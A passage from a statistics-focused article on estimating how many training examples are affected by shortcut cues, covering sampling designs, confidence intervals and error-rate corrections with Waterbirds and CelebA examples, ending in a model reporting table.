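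Common summary scores such as F1 don't measure how accurately a detector estimates a share. In Ravikumar's data, a trivial rule that labelled every title as in the catalogue had an F1 score of 0.78, higher than two of the real matching methods, but it overestimated the share in the catalogue by 36 percentage points. The method Ravikumar chose underestimated the share by only 4 points. It made 24 errors on 201 titles, but they partly cancelled because it missed 16 titles that were in the catalogue and wrongly matched 8 that weren't. Such a detector can be accurate enough to estimate a share but too unreliable for decisions about single examples.

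### Choosing which examples to check

All these error rates come from examples that someone has checked. A random sample is the simplest choice, and it can also turn up cues that no detector was looking for. If a cue is present in 1% of a dataset, the chance that n random examples include at least one instance is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which reaches 95% at n = 299. The sample has to come from the group of interest, however. Waterbirds make up 23% of the Waterbirds training images, so 299 random images would include about 69 of them. For a cue present in 1% of the waterbirds, the chance of meeting it would be only 50%. To look for such cues in both classes, one needs 299 images from each. The calculation also assumes that the person who looks at the images recognises the cue.

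Stratified sampling draws from each group separately, which guarantees enough examples from small groups. The combined sample no longer has the same group proportions as the dataset, so an estimate for the whole dataset has to weight each group's result by the group's size. On Waterbirds, a plain average of the four groups' flagged shares would be 38%, but the test flagged 9.6% of the images.

One can also stratify by the detector's flags. Among the landbirds, the blur test flagged 386 images and left 3,296 unflagged. Suppose an analyst checks 100 flagged and 200 unflagged landbirds, and finds 34 and 3 over water. The estimated number of landbirds over water is

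386 × 34/100 + 3,296 × 3/200 ≈ 131 + 49 = 180

or 4.9% of the class, close to the true 184. Pooling the 300 checked images without weights would have given 37/300, or 12.3%. The calculation doesn't need the recall or the false-positive rate, and it gives an estimate of recall as a by-product (131/180, or 73%).

With the same 300 checks, the uncertainty is about a quarter smaller than for a simple random sample of landbirds. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged images. Finding three affected images in 200 is compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 4.3%, or 17 to 142 missed landbirds. Checking more of the flagged images would hardly narrow this range.

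*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a larger gain from a simulation of a text classifier. The simulation drew 60 examples from each of ten ranges of the classifier's score and weighted the results, which gave estimates of recall with almost three times less variance than estimates from random samples. The gain depends on the score, though. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that stratification often works poorly if the strata are only weakly related to the target defects. If a detector missed most affected examples, they would be spread thinly among the unflagged ones, and stratifying by its flags would help little.

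Rafe and Das applied these ideas to five million crash reports. A keyword search for pregnancies picked out 6,840 reports, and their model confirmed 5,333 of them. To estimate how many pregnancies the search had missed, the model read about a tenth of the remaining reports, and each pregnancy it found counted as about ten. People who could not see the model's answers then checked a sample from each range of its probability scores, and the researchers weighted these checks by how likely each report was to be sampled. The corrected estimate was only 134 higher than the confirmed count. The difference could easily have been larger, since missing a pregnancy in one of every thousand reports would have added about 5,000.

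### Uncertainty in small groups

The usual 95% interval for a share p among n examples, called the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). It fails in small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. If a detector flags none of the two images in a group, the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compared several kinds of interval in simulations, and the Wald interval was among the least accurate. The Wilson interval did better, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also prefers it for small samples. With z = 1.96, it is

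(np + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z√(np(1 − p) + z²/4)/(n + z²)

The blur test flagged 39 of the 56 waterbirds over land. The Wilson interval for this recall is about 57% to 80%.

For zero flags, an exact limit is easy to calculate. If the true share were π, the chance of no flags in n examples would be (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share that is still reasonably compatible with the data:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

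If neither of two examples is flagged, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the affected share is 78%; the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 84%. Delzer and Bender had exactly two validation images in each minority group on most of their datasets, so finding no flags in such a group would be almost no evidence that the share is low. For their eight training images per minority group, the one-sided limit is 31%. Larger datasets can also leave small groups after splitting. Follicles has 117 small growing follicles, so a 10% test set would contain about 12, and finding no flags among them would still allow a share of up to 22%.

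These formulas assume independent examples. If 56 X-rays come from 14 patients, four from each, and results for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the X-rays contain about as much information as 22 independent ones. The interval for a recall of 70% then widens to roughly 49% to 85%. Anglin studied the same problem in data with several texts per author and found that accurate intervals also require an adjustment for the number of authors. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole patients, is an alternative.

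The corrected share combines the uncertainty of three numbers. Lee and colleagues give a formula for its variance, which in the notation used here is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² a(1 − a)/m₀ + π² r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r − a)²

Here n is the number of examples behind the flagged share, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of unaffected and affected examples in the calibration sample. At a prevalence of 5%, the recall term has a weight of only 0.0025, compared with 0.90 for the false-positive term. The most precise estimate for the waterbirds therefore comes from checking seven or eight unaffected images for every affected one. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot sample of about ten affected and ten unaffected examples, then using its error rates to decide how to divide the rest of the calibration sample.

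The formula can also show that the correction isn't worth making because it would make the estimate less precise. Suppose someone checks 300 random waterbirds and finds 15 over land. That gives an estimate of 5%, with an interval of about 3% to 8%. Using the same 300 images to estimate the blur test's error rates, and then correcting the flagged share of the other 813 waterbirds, widens the interval to about 1% to 9%.

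It is possible to use both sources of information. Prediction-powered inference, which Fiedler describes in a version called PPI++, starts from the direct count and adjusts it:

estimate = share affected in the checked sample + λ × (flagged share elsewhere − flagged share in the checked sample)

If the test flagged 8.0% of the checked waterbirds but only 6.4% of the others, the checked sample probably contains slightly too many affected images. With λ = 0.4, the estimate falls from 5.0% to about 4.4%. The method sets λ to minimize the variance, so a poor detector gets a λ near zero and has little effect on the estimate. In Fiedler's simulations, this approach remained fairly reliable when J was low, while the Rogan–Gladen correction became erratic.

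An advantage of the older correction is that the calibration sample need not have the same prevalence as the data. An analyst can fill the sample with affected examples, or take them from an experiment with a planted cue, and still get a valid estimate. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased under such a shift, while prediction-powered inference can become biased. Their argument requires the detector's recall and false-positive rate to be the same in the calibration sample and the data. The blur test shows that this condition can easily fail, even between two classes of the same dataset.

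Comparing two groups requires an interval for the difference between their shares. The bootstrap can provide one by repeatedly resampling both the calibration data and the flagged data with replacement, redoing the whole calculation each time, and measuring how much the difference varies. Neither this interval nor the others account for the variation from retraining the model with a different seed.

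### Unknown groups and groups found by the detector

An analyst without group labels can still use the class labels to report the share of examples flagged in each class. If the test's error rates are also unknown, the analyst can report a range for the prevalence. Edwards and colleagues suggest trying all plausible error rates and discarding those that are incompatible with the data. For the waterbirds, where the test flagged 6.8%, a recall of 50% to 90% and a false-positive rate of 0% to 6% would give a prevalence between 1% and 14%. This range is wide, but reporting only 6.8% would hide the uncertainty.

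Groups defined by the detector can't be used to estimate prevalence, because the detector has by construction flagged 100% of one group and 0% of the other. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* divides each class into flagged and unflagged images this way, which suits its purpose of rebalancing the training data. The group sizes would also be wrong for estimating prevalence. The "minority" landbird group would contain 386 images, of which only 130 show birds over water. Similarly, SpRAy's labels tripled the size of one minority group on CelebA Smiling.

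Human checks can introduce the same circularity. Ravikumar first showed annotators only the catalogue entries retrieved by the matching method being tested. If the method failed to retrieve the right entry, the annotators could not find it either, so the method's recall appeared to be exactly 100%. Ravikumar discarded these labels and built a separate index to supply the candidates. Checking only the examples a detector ranks highest has the same flaw, because annotators never see the affected examples it ranked low.

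Annotators should also not see the detector's verdict while they are checking. Ravikumar's form displayed it. When the annotator relabelled 59 titles with the verdict hidden, 94.9% of the labels were the same, but some of the candidate entries had changed too, so this does not rule out that seeing the verdict influenced the original labels.

### Demographic groups that cut across the cue

Readers often want to know whether a shortcut affects women more than men, or older patients more than younger ones. In CelebA Blond, sex is itself the cue, so splitting the data by hair colour and sex gives the usual four groups. More often, each demographic group includes examples with and without the cue, and a difference between the groups can have more than one cause.

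Take an invented pneumothorax detector that relies on chest drains. Removing the drain from the image, or adding one where there is none, changes the prediction for 60% of the patients with a drain and 5% of those without, for women and men alike. If 50% of the male patients and 20% of the female patients have a drain, then

men: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 5% = 32.5%

women: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%

The shortcut affects twice as many men, but only because more of them have drains. The overall shares show which group bears more of the risk in this hospital, while the shares within each cue value show whether the model treats men and women with the same kind of image differently. Epidemiologists would also standardise the comparison by calculating both groups' shares for the same mix of patients. If 35% of each group had drains, both shares would be about 24%.

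The detector's error rates may also differ between demographic groups, so each group needs its own estimates, as landbirds and waterbirds do. Splitting the data this way soon leaves too few examples in each group. The CelebA Blond test set has 20,260 images but only 165 in its smallest group. Dividing those into three age bands would leave about 55 images in each, and a recall estimated from 55 images has an interval more than 20 points wide. When a subgroup is too small for a useful estimate, the table should still include it, with its size and wide interval, because leaving it out suggests there was nothing to find.

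### A model table

The left column below lists what a report on affected examples needs to include. The right column gives these items for the blur test on Waterbirds and notes which are missing. The intervals are Wilson intervals calculated from the published figures.

| What to state | Blur test on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| Meaning of "affected" | shortcut-conflicting: the background suggests the wrong class |
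| Unit and denominator | images, as a share of all training images in the class |
| Model | one ResNet-50, trained until convergence with one random seed |
| Data | 4,795 images, all of which the model trained on |
| Cue and source of the group labels | land or water background; labels supplied with the dataset, independent of the detector |
| Detector and threshold | flag if a blur with kernel size 21 changes the predicted class; no other kernel sizes tried, although a stronger blur would probably change more predictions |
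| Group sizes | landbirds: 3,498 over land, 184 over water; waterbirds: 56 over land, 1,057 over water |
| Flags in each group | landbirds: 256 over land (7.3%), 130 over water (70.7%); waterbirds: 39 over land (69.6%), 37 over water (3.5%) |
| Examples checked | all, using the dataset's labels, so no sampling weights |
| Recall, with 95% interval | landbirds 70.7% (64% to 77%); waterbirds 69.6% (57% to 80%) |
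| False-positive rate, with 95% interval | landbirds 7.3% (6.5% to 8.2%); waterbirds 3.5% (2.6% to 4.8%) |
| Flagged share, uncorrected | landbirds 10.5%; waterbirds 6.8% |
| Corrected share | 5.0% in both classes, which is guaranteed here because the error rates come from the same images |
| Separate calibration data | none |
| Demographic groups | not applicable |
| Variation that the intervals leave out | other seeds, blur strengths, models and datasets |
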